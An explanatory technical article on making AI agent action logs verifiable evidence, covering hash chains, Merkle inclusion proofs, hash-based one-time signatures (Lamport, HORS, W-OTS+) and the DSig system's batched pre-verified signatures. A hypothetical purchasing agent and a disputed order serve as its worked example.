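# Signing every action an AI agent takes: can amortised hash-based signatures make agent logs cheap enough to keep?

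## What turns an AI agent's log into evidence?

An action log is the ordered record of what an AI agent did, such as the pages it fetched, the files it wrote, the messages it sent and the orders it placed. Operators mostly keep these logs to find faults. But when an agent's work runs across several organisations, somebody may later have to prove which agent did what, and convince a person who has no reason to trust whoever kept the log. One proposal is to sign every action cryptographically as it happens, but signing takes computing time and signatures take up space. *DSig* (Aguilera, Burgelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that makes signing and checking much faster inside a data centre, though its signatures are larger. The system was built for databases, trading systems and similar services, not for agents, but signing agent logs also involves signing a great many small records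 quickly.

An agent here is a language model running in a loop. It plans, acts through tools, reads the results and plans again. The model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, has to carry out each tool call and return the result. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness usually writes the log as well. An action is one step that has an effect outside the model or requests information from outside it, so reading counts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation to include both low-risk reads and consequential writes. That is sensible for a log, because what an agent read often explains what it did next.

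*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes three sources for the log: events that the harness already emits (the prompt, the tool call, the reply), a transcript that the harness keeps, and a proxy that records all model and tool traffic passing through it. In that design, both the log store and the signing key sit outside the tools that the agent can call. If the agent could edit its own transcript, the auditor would have very little reliable evidence.

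In an invented example, a firm runs a purchasing agent that a cloud operator hosts. An employee asks for 400 pump seals, and the log for the morning has seven entries.

| Entry | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| d0 | 09:04 | Searches a trade directory for pump seals |
| d1 | 09:10 | Asks a supplier it has just found there for a quote |
| d2 | 09:13 | Reads the reply: €12 a seal |
| d3 | 10:10 | Orders 400 seals from that supplier |
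| d4 | 10:11 | Reads the supplier's confirmation |
| d5 | 10:12 | Writes the order into the firm's accounts |
| d6 | 10:12 | Messages the employee |

The firm had never dealt with this supplier before 09:10. Six months later an auditor reads the log because the supplier wants €48,000 for 4,000 seals, but the firm expected to pay €4,800. The supplier's server also has a record of the order, showing 4,000 seals. The auditor has two conflicting records, each from a party with money at stake, and did not see the order being sent.

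A real entry would hold more than a line of text. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives sample records for an agent that sends email. Each entry contains an identifier for matching it with other parties' records, the agent's name and version, the user it acted for, the tool, the arguments, the time and a fingerprint of the attachment. None of these fields settles the dispute over the seals, because either side could have typed them in afterwards.

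### Hashes, shared keys and signatures

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 32 bytes. Changing 400 to 4,000 in the order produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. An auditor who had noted the digest of d3 on the morning of the order could therefore detect any later edit to d3. But hashing involves no secret, so anyone who edits the entry can also compute a new digest for it. A digest stored beside its entry protects against little more than accidental changes.

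A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key, which the sender and the intended receivers must first establish between them, according to *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, an overview page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If the agent and the supplier had done this, the agent could compute a short tag from the order and the key and send it with the order. The supplier would repeat the computation and compare the tags. If they matched, the supplier could be confident that the order came from the agent's side, because only the two of them hold the key and the supplier knows that it did not write the order itself.

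The auditor cannot tell which order is real, because both tags pass. The supplier could have computed a valid tag for 4,000 seals at any point in the last six months, and the firm could have done the same for 400. Giving the auditor the key to check the tags only adds a third person able to forge them. Aguilera and colleagues make the same point about SSL/TLS, the protocol behind encrypted web connections, which gives the two ends an authenticated channel but proves nothing to anyone else. An order sent over an ordinary secure web connection therefore leaves neither side with proof it could show to a third party.

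Digital signatures fix this by using two keys. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign the order, the agent's side hashes it and feeds the digest and the private key into the signing algorithm. To check the signature, the supplier needs only the order, the signature and the public key, and it can't use them to make a new signature. EdDSA (Ed25519), a fast and widely used scheme based on elliptic curves, produces 64-byte signatures.

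A signature is transferable because signing and checking need different keys. Its receiver can pass it on to convince a third party. In the example Aguilera and colleagues give, Alice signs a message to Bob, and Bob can then prove to Carol that Alice signed it. In the purchase, Alice is the firm, Bob the supplier and Carol the auditor. Cryptographers use the term non-repudiation to mean that the signer cannot credibly deny the signature later.

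A signature is much better evidence against its signer than in the signer's favour. To claim its €48,000, the supplier has to produce an order for 4,000 seals with a signature that verifies under the firm's public key, and it cannot make one without the firm's private key. That is strong protection for the firm. The firm's own signed entry for 400 seals is much weaker evidence in its favour, since the firm could have signed that entry last week. The supplier's signature on the confirmation in d4 would help the firm. To judge a signed log as evidence, an auditor therefore needs to know who signed it and who is now relying on the signature.

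All of this also depends on the auditor knowing which public key belongs to whom. The auditor can look up the purchasing agent's name in a public-key directory and find the key it used in the month of the order. Such a directory is usually called a public key infrastructure, and Aguilera and colleagues note that it can range from an administrator installing keys by hand to a full system. Installing keys by hand works when everybody is known beforehand, but at 09:04 nobody at the firm had heard of the supplier.

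### Tying the entries together

Seven signed entries are still seven loose slips of paper. Somebody could remove one or shuffle two, and every remaining signature would verify. A hash chain deals with this by putting into each entry the hash of the entry before it. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, spell out a version for agents. A server first signs an opening record with the session's identity, its start time and a rule for which actions the log must cover. The hash of that record is the first link. For each later entry e_j the new link is

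`link_j = Hash(e_j ‖ link_{j−1})`

where ‖ means joining the two pieces end to end. When the session closes, the server signs the last link. To check the log, a verifier recomputes every link from the start and compares the end result with the signed one. If somebody has changed 400 to 4,000 in d3, the link at d3 changes, and so do those at d4, d5 and d6, and the last no longer matches. Since the entries carry their recorded links, the verifier can also say where the trouble starts.

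The log's value as evidence depends heavily on the final signature. A person who holds the whole log and the signing key can alter d3, recompute four links in well under a second and sign again. Keita and Homan therefore give the key to a separate attestation service, which receives only hashes, not the content. An outsider's copy of the old last link would also be enough to reveal the change.

A chain is awkward when the auditor needs only one entry. To tie d3 to the signed last link they must also have everything that came after it, which for a busy agent could be a million entries, many of them about other suppliers. A Merkle tree avoids this. It hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root that commits to them all. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the 2021 description of a protocol for public logs of website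 certificates, work through an example with seven entries, which happens to fit the purchase:

```
             root
           /      \
         k          l
       /   \      /   \
      g     h    i     j
     / \   / \  / \    |
    a   b c   d e  f   |
    |   | |   | |  |   |
   d0  d1 d2 d3 d4 d5  d6
```

To show that the order d3 is in the log, the firm hands over d3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes c, g and l. The auditor hashes d3 to get d, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h to get k, and combines k with l. If the result equals the root that the log's keeper signed, d3 is in the tree at that place. Before hashing, the protocol puts one fixed byte in front of an entry and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The proof grows much more slowly than the log. For a log of a million entries it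 takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and the auditor never sees the other 999,999 entries.

### Four properties that people run together

Keita and Homan write mainly about experimental results in scientific papers, but they extend their argument to agents and call the goal agent nonrepudiation. Their definition starts with a designation, a rule that specifies which actions need a log entry, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. For each of those actions, the record must bind together the agent's identity, the action's inputs and outputs, and its position in the session. If anyone, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters any of these after the session, a verifier must be able to detect it and identify the altered entry.

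Three guarantees follow. Existence means that no party can deny that the action took place or that this agent took it. Content means that no party can claim inputs or outputs other than those recorded, such as a different number where the log has 400. Order means that no party can move the action to a different position. The content guarantee covers only what the log recorded at the time, not what would happen if the agent ran again, since a second run might word the order differently or pick another supplier. When several agents work at once, order is only partial. If two sub-agents had collected quotes side by side, the record need not show which finished first.

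For judging an actual log I find it more useful to ask about four properties separately.

 They are attribution, integrity, order and completeness, and different tools supply them.

Attribution links an action to whoever took it. A signature and a directory partly provide that link. Surapani and colleagues consider it reliably achievable to prove that the holder of a key made a signature, but they call it an open problem to prove that a human understood and intended the particular effect. The firm's signature on d3 shows that somebody with access to the agent's key signed an order for 400 seals. If the key is on the cloud operator's machines, the signer may have been the operator.

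Integrity means that an entry has not changed since it was written. Signatures and hashes are very good at detecting changes, but they can't show that the entry is true, because a false entry can be signed and verified too.

The order of log entries can by itself determine whether an agent broke a rule. Zhao gives a constructed example in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. For one email, the authorisation server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the sending at 10:02:14 and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. If the email had been sent before it was approved, it would have broken the policy. A timestamp only records what the entry's writer claimed the time was, but a chain fixes the order of one writer's entries once an outsider holds a later link. In this example three systems wrote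 the entries, so the auditor still has to compare their clocks.

Completeness means that every action that should have an entry has one. Suppose the agent had also read a quote of €9 from another supplier at 09:20 and the harness never logged it. All seven signatures would verify and the chain would be unbroken, but the auditor could not tell from the log that there had been a cheaper offer. A log can therefore have integrity without being complete. Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record has every event), and Zhao cites the auditing standard ISA 315 for this distinction. Operators of agents are less careful. One of the six common claims that Zhao examines is "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof", which joins two properties that need quite different evidence.

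### Records that cross organisations

Several groups want agent logs that can serve as evidence. Buyers and auditors want to check the claims operators make about their agents in system documentation, procurement answers and incident reports. People who delegate a task to an agent may want to contest what it did in their name. Regulators have an interest too, and the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, asked the public in February 2026 how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to tie those actions to a human's authorisation.

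Inside one company, ordinary methods can often handle the problem. A logged change belongs to a session, the session belongs to a user who logged in, and one administrator can vouch for the whole path. Surapani and colleagues describe how this breaks down when a request passes through several agents. Each step may carry a valid credential, but nothing preserves the path from the last action back to the task that a human approved. They call this the attribution gap, and they cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They qualify the figure with "if representative", which is a fair caution for an industry survey, but even if the figure were twice as high, many actions could not be traced to a person.

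Surapani and colleagues break the difficulty into three parts, all of which arise in the purchase. The auditor must match events across the systems of the firm, the cloud operator and the supplier, which use different formats and clocks. The employee's original request for 400 seals must stay with the order to its last step, although an agent along the way may summarise or drop it. And all the logs must still exist, and still agree, after six months. Within one organisation, somebody can take charge of this, most naturally whoever runs the software that assigns work to the agents, but nobody has that role across both the firm and the supplier. In comparing existing mechanisms, Surapani and colleagues find that the tools for attribution and tamper-resistant audit are well developed within a single organisation but fail at its boundary, because the tools depend on a custodian that a cross-organisational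 workflow does not have.

If anyone can check a signature, the supplier has less need for a custodian, because it can keep the signed order and show it to anyone. But the supplier can't tell from the signature whether to trust a key it first saw at 09:10. NIST's planned project starts with agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over them. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first effort, and to the supplier, the firm's purchasing agent was such an agent.

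## How can hash functions alone sign a message, and why only once?

A hash is easy to compute and infeasible to invert, which is enough to build a signature, even though a digest alone doesn't show who wrote a log entry. The signer picks a random secret, publishes its hash, and reveals the secret later. Anyone can then hash the revealed value and compare the result with the published hash. If they match, the value came from the signer, since nobody else could have worked it out from the hash. A hash-based signature is a set of such secrets, and the message determines which ones the signer reveals.

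In a note on the 1979 report *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recalls that the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie described the problem of signing a digital document to him in a Berkeley coffee house in about 1975, and that he proposed a solution on the spot. The scheme needed perhaps 64 bits of published key for every bit signed, and Lamport calls it "not very practical", but it was the first digital signature algorithm.

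### Two secrets for every bit

Suppose the purchasing agent could send only two-bit messages. The first bit is 0 for a quote and 1 for an order. The second is 0 for 400 seals and 1 for 4,000. The agent's side draws four random secrets and publishes the four hashes as its public key.

| | Secret for 0 | Secret for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | a0 (quote) | a1 (order) |
| Second bit | b0 (400) | b1 (4,000) |

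To sign "order 400", which is encoded as the bits 10, the agent's side reveals a1 and b0. The supplier hashes both and compares the results with the public key. The supplier cannot change the message to an order for 4,000, because that would require b1, and it has only b1's hash.

Now suppose the agent's side had used the same key an hour earlier to ask for a quote on 4,000 seals, encoded as 01. That signature revealed a0 and b1. With both signatures, the supplier holds all four secrets and can combine a1 and b1 into a valid signature on "order 4,000", a message the agent never sent. An auditor could not tell this signature from a genuine one.

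Reuse can do less harm than this. If the two messages had been "order 400" and "order 4,000", the supplier would hold three secrets, which combine only into those same two messages. In general, two signed messages that differ at h positions let a forger sign 2^h messages. Real signers sign a digest, and two unrelated 128-bit digests differ at about 64 positions, so roughly 2^64 of the 2^128 possible digests become forgeable. The supplier would still have to reword a profitable order about 2^64 times to find a version with one of those digests. That is a lot of work, but far less than the 2^128 attempts people normally expect a forgery to take.

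The scheme is also bulky. Signing a 128-bit digest takes 256 secrets, and each signature reveals half of them. *On-Line/Off-Line Digital Signatures* (Even, Goldreich and Micali, 1994) calls the long keys and signatures "somewhat repelling".

### A few secrets out of a long list

HORS ("Hash to Obtain Random Subset") makes signatures shorter by revealing only a few secrets from a large supply. Reyzin and Reyzin designed it in *Better than BiBa* (2002) to make signatures fast to check. The signer holds a numbered list of t secrets and publishes their hashes as the public key. To sign, it hashes the message, splits the digest into k pieces, reads each piece as a number and reveals the secrets at those k places in the list. The verifier hashes the message to get the same k numbers, then hashes the revealed secrets and compares the results with the corresponding hashes in the public key.

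With t = 8 and k = 3, a digest of 101 001 110 gives the numbers 5, 1 and 6, so the signer reveals secrets 5, 1 and 6. A forger can now sign any message whose three numbers are all among these, which covers 27 of the 512 possible digests, or about 5%. If the signer uses the key again and reveals secrets 2, 6 and 7, the forger has five secrets and can sign 125 of the 512, or about 24%.

After r signatures, a random message is forgeable with probability at most (rk/t)^k. Reyzin and Reyzin suggest t = 1,024 and k = 16, which gives 2^-96 after one signature and 2^-64 after four. A HORS key therefore loses security gradually, and a signer who expects to use it a few times can start with a longer list. The formula assumes that the attacker picks the messages to be signed before seeing their digests. An attacker who can try many messages beforehand has a better chance of forging a signature.

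Digests with repeated numbers are another weakness. An attacker needs only one secret to forge a signature on a message that hashes to 5, 5, 5. *Fast and Post-Quantum Authentication for Real-time Next Generation Networks with Bloom Filter* (Sedghighadikolaei and Yavuz, 2024) fixes this by having the signer append a counter to the message and raise it until all k numbers differ. The verifier rejects any signature with a repeated number.

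Checking is quick, since with k = 16 the verifier computes just 17 hashes, but the public key is large. For 128-bit security with k = 16, the formula requires t = 4,096, so at 16 bytes a hash the public key takes 64 KiB, and it can be used for only one message. Revealing 64 secrets instead of 16 reduces the key to 4 KiB but requires four times as many hashes to check. Aguilera and colleagues considered HORS for DSig, where each signature has to carry the public key or some substitute for it, but recommended a different scheme.

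### A chain behind every secret

That scheme signs several bits with each secret by hashing it repeatedly. *Hash-Based Signatures* (Buchmann and Hülsing, 2015) credits the first idea to Winternitz and the full scheme to Even and colleagues. DSig uses a later version, which Hülsing introduced in *W-OTS+* (2013).

The signer hashes a secret, hashes the result, and so on, until it has a chain of d values. (This chain is separate from the hash chain that links log entries.) The secret is at position 0, and the signer publishes the last value, at position d − 1. Anyone who learns a value in between can hash it forward to the end, but cannot work backwards to earlier values.

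To sign a digest, the signer writes it in base d and assigns each digit its own chain. With d = 4, every two bits make one digit from 0 to 3. For each digit, the signer reveals the value at that position in the chain. The verifier hashes this value the remaining number of times and checks that the result matches the published value.

Take the eight-bit digest 10 01 11 00, whose digits are 2, 1, 3 and 0. Four revealed values would not be safe on their own. The supplier could hash the first one forward from position 2 to position 3 and would then have a signature on 3, 1, 3, 0. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum, which adds up how far each digit falls short of 3:

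`(3 − 2) + (3 − 1) + (3 − 3) + (3 − 0) = 6`

In base 4, six is written 12, so the checksum digits are 1 and 2, and they get two more chains.

| | Digest digits | Checksum digits |
|---|---|---|
| Positions the signer reveals | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Hashes left for the verifier | 1, 2, 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Positions the supplier needs for its altered digest | 3, 1, 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Raising the first digit to 3 lowers the checksum to 5, which is 11 in base 4. The supplier now needs the value at position 1 in the last chain, but it has only the value at position 2 and would have to run the hash backwards. Any other alteration creates the same problem. If a forger lowers a digest digit, they need an earlier value in that digit's chain. If they only raise digits, the checksum falls, so at least one checksum digit also falls and they need an earlier value in its chain.

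The protection disappears if the signer uses the key a second time. Say the second digest has the digits 1, 3, 0 and 2, whose checksum is also 6. In each chain, the supplier can now start from the lower of the two revealed positions, which are 1, 1, 0, 0 for the digest and 1, 2 for the checksum. It can then hash forward to sign 3, 2, 1, 0, for example, because that checksum is 6 as well. In total, the supplier can forge signatures for 42 of the 256 possible digests, compared with none after one signature.

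Fluhrer (2023), in *Oops, I did it again revisited; another look at reusing one-time signatures*, calculated how much a second signature from the same key helps a forger at the sizes that current standards use. For each of a large number of random message pairs, Fluhrer computed how many digests a forger could sign after seeing both signatures. The number depends heavily on chance, because two digests with very different digits reveal much more than two similar ones. With 256-bit digests and d = 16, the strongest setting tested, only 1.4% of the pairs would require the forger to compute at least 2^80 hashes. With the same digest size and d = 256, about a fifth of the pairs would require at most 2^40. At 100 nanoseconds a hash, one processor core could compute 2^40 hashes in about 30 hours.

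An earlier analysis had in most cases put the remaining security even lower, because it wrongly treated the checksum digits as random and independent of the message. With 256-bit digests and d = 16, the leading checksum digit is 1 about 80% of the time and 2 in nearly all other cases. When both signatures have the same leading checksum digit, as 68% of pairs do, forging is noticeably harder. Fluhrer still concludes, as the earlier analysis did, that a signer must never reuse a key. DSig's setting, a 128-bit digest with d = 4, was not among those tested, but the method of forgery works there too.

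### Bytes against hashes

The size of a W-OTS+ signature depends on the digest length and d. A 128-bit digest with d = 4 has 64 digits. If all of them are 0, the checksum reaches its maximum of 64 × 3 = 192. Writing 192 in base 4 takes four digits, because three only go up to 63. The signature therefore holds one value from each of 64 + 4 = 68 chains. In DSig each value takes 18 bytes, so the signature takes 68 × 18 = 1,224 bytes, about 19 times the size of an EdDSA signature.

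The 18-byte length comes from Hülsing's security proof. A forger can attack any chain at any position, and the proof accounts for this with a factor of roughly d × d × 68, or 1,088, which reduces security by about 10 bits. An 18-byte value has 144 bits, so 133.9 bits of security remain. With 17 bytes, security would be just below 126 bits, short of the usual 128.

W-OTS+ combines each value with a public random mask before hashing it. With the masks, its security proof needs to assume only that nobody can find a second input with the same hash as a given one. Some earlier versions relied on nobody finding any two inputs with the same hash. For an n-bit hash, such a pair turns up after about 2^(n/2) attempts, so those versions need longer values for the same security.

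A larger d packs more bits into each digit, so there are fewer chains but each is longer. The sizes below are for the revealed values alone, with a 128-bit digest and 18-byte values. The hash counts come from Aguilera and colleagues.

| Depth d | Chains | Signature (bytes) | Hashes to make a key | Average hashes to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 136 | 2,448 | 136 | 68 |
| 4 | 68 | 1,224 | 204 | 102 |
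| 8 | 46 | 828 | 322 | 161 |
| 16 | 35 | 630 | 525 | 263 |
| 32 | 28 | 504 | 868 | 434 |

Going from d = 2 to d = 4 halves the signature and takes 50% more hashes, which is a good trade-off. The trade-off gets steadily worse as d increases further. Between d = 4 and d = 32, the signature shrinks by a little under 60%, while the number of hashes more than quadruples. The smaller signature could still be worth having for a log that is stored for years and rarely checked. DSig has to sign and verify quickly, and Aguilera and colleagues chose d = 4.

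A W-OTS+ signer computes every value in every chain when it makes the key. If it stores them, it can sign by copying out the right 68 values, without any further chain hashing. The verifier reaches the end of each chain by hashing, so it can reconstruct the public key from the signature. W-OTS+ signatures therefore don't need to include the published values, which made HORS signatures so bulky.

### Signing more than one message

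A log with a million entries needs a million single-use keys, and an auditor cannot realistically look up a million public keys in a directory. The auditor needs a way to authenticate each key using one long-lived public key.

*A Certified Digital Signature* (Merkle, 1990) uses a Merkle tree to put many single-use keys under one public root. The signer makes all the keys in advance, places the hashes of their public halves at the bottom of the tree and publishes only the root. Each signature then contains the key's number, the single-use signature and an inclusion proof for the key. With about a million keys, the proof takes 640 bytes, the same as for a log of that length. Making each key takes 204 hashes, so the signer must compute more than 200 million hashes before it can publish the root.

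XMSS and LMS, two standard schemes of this kind, have variants that stack the trees. A key in an upper tree signs the root of a lower one, so the signer can build the lower trees as it needs them. In both schemes, the signer must keep track of which keys it has used. A draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, describes the private key as a finite collection of single-use keys, usually generated from a seed, together with a record of their use. If the signer restores that record from an old backup, it may use a key twice. NIST approves XMSS and LMS in its *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, but considers them unsuitable for general use because their security depends on managing this record carefully.

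SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, doesn't need a record of used keys. It hashes the message with a randomiser to choose a key at the bottom of a very large stack of trees, so two messages rarely get the same key. These bottom keys use a descendant of HORS that stays secure if a key is occasionally reused. Higher up, SLH-DSA uses Winternitz keys to sign the roots of lower trees. Fluhrer points out that a fault during the computation could make one of those Winternitz keys sign two different values, which could let an attacker forge messages.

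Even, Goldreich and Micali took another route and let a traditional signature vouch for each single-use key. They wanted to sign quickly on smart cards and electronic wallets, where the slow part of a traditional signature could only begin once the message was known. Their method moves that part forward:

1. Before there is any message, the signer makes a single-use key pair and signs its public half with its traditional private key. It stores the pair and this signature.
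2. When a message arrives, the signer takes an unused pair from the store and signs the message with the single-use private key.
3. It sends the single-use public key, the traditional signature on that key and the single-use signature on the message.
4. The verifier checks that the traditional signature covers the single-use key, and that the single-use key signed the message.

The first step is the offline phase and the rest happens online. The signer can keep making new keys, so there is no fixed limit on the number of messages, and the auditor needs only the signer's traditional public key. To forge an order, the supplier would have to either break the single-use scheme for a key the firm had already vouched for, or forge the firm's traditional signature on a new key. Even and colleagues show that if a forger succeeds with probability p after seeing Q signatures, then either the traditional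 scheme breaks with probability at least p/2, or a single-use key breaks with probability at least p/(2Q). The second bound is divided by Q because the forger needs to break only one of the Q keys.

Shamir and Tauman Kalai (2001), in *Improved Online/Offline Signature Schemes*, objected that the method is "not very practical" because it makes signatures so long. The length grows with the square of the security level, since a higher level needs both more secrets and longer ones. They proposed a hash function with a trapdoor, which lets the signer fit a new message to a hash that it signed earlier. With W-OTS+, the length still grows quadratically, but the signatures are short enough to be tolerable inside a data centre. A hybrid signature that combines W-OTS+ at d = 4 with a 64-byte EdDSA signature takes at least 1,288 bytes. DSig's signatures take 1,584 bytes, partly because it authenticates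 keys in batches.

The hybrid also has the weaknesses of its traditional half. Preuß Mattsson, Smeets and Thormarker (2021), in *Quantum-Resistant Cryptography*, expect that a large enough quantum computer would break elliptic-curve schemes such as EdDSA within hours, while an attack on hash functions would take many billions of years. Someone with such a computer could recover the firm's EdDSA key, use it to vouch for a single-use key of their own, and sign anything in the firm's name. XMSS, LMS and SLH-DSA signatures would withstand that attack because they depend only on hashes.

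The original online/offline method does the slow part of signing earlier but doesn't reduce the total work. The signer still makes a traditional signature and a single-use key for every message, and the verifier still has to check the traditional signature when the message arrives. This check added little delay in the variant of Rabin's scheme that Even and colleagues chose, where it takes a single modular multiplication. The delay is a much bigger problem with EdDSA, where checking takes longer than signing. Aguilera and colleagues measured 18.9 microseconds to sign and 35.6 to check.

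## How does checking keys in the background make signatures fast?

An EdDSA check takes 35.6 microseconds, which is a problem only for a machine whose own work takes less time. Some data-centre services are that fast. HERD, a database for small values, answers a request in about 2.5 microseconds, and a message crosses the data centre's network in about one. When Aguilera and colleagues added EdDSA signatures to services of this kind, the signatures took up 79% to 95.6% of the response time. Signing messages in batches would let a machine handle more of them per second, but the first message in each batch would have to wait for the last.

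DSig batches the keys instead. Inside a data centre, the same few machines exchange messages all day, so a signer can usually predict which ones will check its signatures. It can make single-use keys in advance, sign them with EdDSA and send them to those likely verifiers. The verifiers check the EdDSA signature before any message arrives, which is called pre-verification. The signer's statement of who will probably check a signature is called the verifier hint.

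Pre-verification takes the slow check off the critical path, which is the work that must finish before a request can proceed. A processor still has to do that check at some point, but amortised signing reduces the total work because one EdDSA signature covers 128 keys.

### One key, from seed to signature

In the purchase, DSig suits entry d5 best. At 10:12 the agent writes the order into the firm's accounts, and the agent's side has known the accounts server all along. Suppose the agent and the server both run in the cloud operator's data centre, and the server accepts only signed writes. Key number 37 in its batch will sign d5.

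The signing program makes its keys from a 256-bit seed, which it forms from hardware randomness when it starts. For each key, it hashes the seed together with the key's number using BLAKE3, a hash function that can give output of any length. It cuts 1,224 bytes of output into 68 secrets of 18 bytes. Each secret starts a chain, and the program computes the next three values by hashing three times in succession with Haraka, a very fast hash function for short inputs that borrows its core from the AES cipher. The program keeps all four values of every chain, so a stored key takes 68 × 4 × 18 = 4,896 bytes.

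A DSig signer draws a new seed when it restarts and never returns to its old keys, so it avoids the key reuse that restoring an old backup can cause with XMSS and LMS. Copying a running virtual machine would still be dangerous, because both copies would hold the same seed and unused keys, and each could sign a different message with the same key.

The program hashes each public key to a 32-byte digest and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 128 digests. It signs only the root with EdDSA, which takes 18.9 microseconds, or about 0.15 microseconds per key.

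The signer sends the 128 digests and the EdDSA signature to the accounts server. This takes 128 × 32 + 64 = 4,160 bytes, or 32.5 per key, which Aguilera and colleagues give as 33. A full public key would take 1,224 bytes. Each signature sent later contains enough information to rebuild its public key, so sending the full keys in advance would nearly double the traffic.

In pre-verification, the accounts server rebuilds the tree from the digests and checks the EdDSA signature on its root. The 35.6 microseconds are spread over 128 keys, which is 0.28 microseconds per key, so one core can approve about 3.6 million keys a second. The server stores the tree in a cache, which holds the latest 1,024 keys from each signer and takes about 100 KiB per signer.

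**Signing.** At 10:12 the signer on the agent's side takes key 37 from the queue to sign entry d5. It hashes the entry together with the public key and a fresh random number, called a nonce, to get a 128-bit digest. It then copies out the 68 stored values that the digest and its checksum select. Finally, it attaches the Merkle proof for key 37 and the EdDSA signature on the root, both of which it already has. This takes 0.7 microseconds because the signer computes only one hash and copies everything else.

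To check the signature, the server computes the same digest and hashes the 68 values forward to the ends of their chains. It then hashes the 68 end values into a single digest and compares it with the one cached for key 37. That last hash takes about 1.3 microseconds and is needed because only digests were sent in advance. The whole check takes 5.1 microseconds.

The server also compares the Merkle proof with its cached tree. It already trusts key 37, so it doesn't need this check to know that the write is genuine. But without the check, if the agent's side attached a false proof, the server would accept a write that it could never prove to anyone else. The comparison is quick because the tree is already in memory. Afterwards, the server holds a signature that an auditor can check six months later with only the EdDSA public key and no cache.

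### The two procedures

In pseudocode, with the batching included, the signer runs one procedure in the background and another when an application asks for a signature:

```
SIGNER, BACKGROUND
whenever a group's queue holds fewer than 512 keys:
    make 128 single-use key pairs from the seed
    build a Merkle tree over the 128 public-key digests
    sign the root with EdDSA
    send the digests and the EdDSA signature to the group
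    add the key pairs to the group's queue

SIGNER, FOREGROUND
sign(message, hint):
    pick the smallest group that contains everyone in the hint
    remove one key pair from that group's queue
    sign the message with the single-use private key
    return the single-use signature, the Merkle proof
           and the EdDSA signature on the root
```

A group is a set of machines that tend to check the same signatures. An administrator sets up the list of groups beforehand. In the services that Aguilera and colleagues tried, the list was short and obvious, often with one machine per group. If the application gives no hint, the signer uses a default group that always contains every known machine. A full queue takes about 3 MiB of memory per group, mostly for the stored chains.

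The verifier also has two procedures:

```
VERIFIER, BACKGROUND
when a batch arrives from a signer:
    rebuild the Merkle tree from the digests
    if the EdDSA signature on the root is valid:
        store the tree in the cache under that signer

VERIFIER, FOREGROUND
verify(message, signature, signer):
    hash the revealed values forward to recover the public key
    hash the public key to get its digest
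    if the digest and proof match a cached tree from this signer:
        accept
    otherwise:
        compute the root from the digest and the proof
        accept only if the EdDSA signature on that root is valid
```

The last branch is slower, but it ensures that a hint affects only how fast a signature can be checked, not who can check it. A third function, canVerifyFast, lets an application check whether a key is already in the cache before verifying the signature. The whole implementation is about 3,000 lines of C++. The code is public and won a Distinguished Artifact Award at OSDI 2024, the systems conference where the work appeared.

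### Where the 1,584 bytes go

Most of a DSig signature consists of the 68 revealed values. The rest ties the single-use key to the signer's EdDSA key.

| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 68 revealed values of 18 bytes | 1,224 |
| Merkle proof: 7 hashes of 32 bytes | 224 |
| EdDSA signature on the root | 64 |
| Smaller fields, including the nonce | 72 |
| Total | 1,584 |

The last three rows add up to 360 bytes, whatever chain depth d the signer chooses. With the longest chains in the comparison, d = 32, the whole signature still takes 864 bytes. So even with four times the hashing, the signature would be more than 13 times the size of EdDSA's 64 bytes.

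Batching is the reason each signature carries 224 bytes of proof. Without it, each key would need its own EdDSA signature, which would take the signer 18.9 microseconds per key instead of 0.15. Each doubling of the batch size reduces the time per key further, but by less than the doubling before, and adds 32 bytes to every signature. In tests with a single core, signing was fastest with batches of 32 keys, at 135,000 signatures a second, and checking was fastest with batches of 4,096, at 206,000. Aguilera and colleagues chose 128 as a compromise. The batch size hardly affects the delay for a single message, because the batch is ready long before the message exists.

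### What a forger would have to break

To forge a write to the accounts, an outsider would need a message, a single-use key and a set of signatures that pass the verifier's procedure. A key can pass in two ways, so the security argument has two cases.

1. If the key is in the cache, the server has already checked an EdDSA signature on its batch. An honest signer signs only batches of its own keys, so the key is one the agent's side made, unless the forger can forge EdDSA signatures.
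2. If the key is not in the cache, the server makes the same EdDSA check on the spot, and the same reasoning applies.
3. Either way, the forger has to use a key that the agent's side made, without knowing its secrets. They must therefore forge a W-OTS+ signature on a new message.

The Merkle tree also requires BLAKE3 to make it infeasible to find a second public key with the same digest as key 37, because a forger could put that key in the tree without changing the root. Breaking DSig therefore means breaking EdDSA, W-OTS+ or one of the two hash functions. EdDSA gives about 128 bits of security and W-OTS+ with these settings gives 133.9, so by this reasoning DSig is about as strong as ordinary EdDSA.

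The 133.9 bits apply to a single key, but a busy signer uses many. With a million keys, the bound by Even, Goldreich and Micali lowers the guarantee by about 20 bits, to somewhat less than 114. Nobody could carry out 2^113 attempts, so the loss makes no practical difference.

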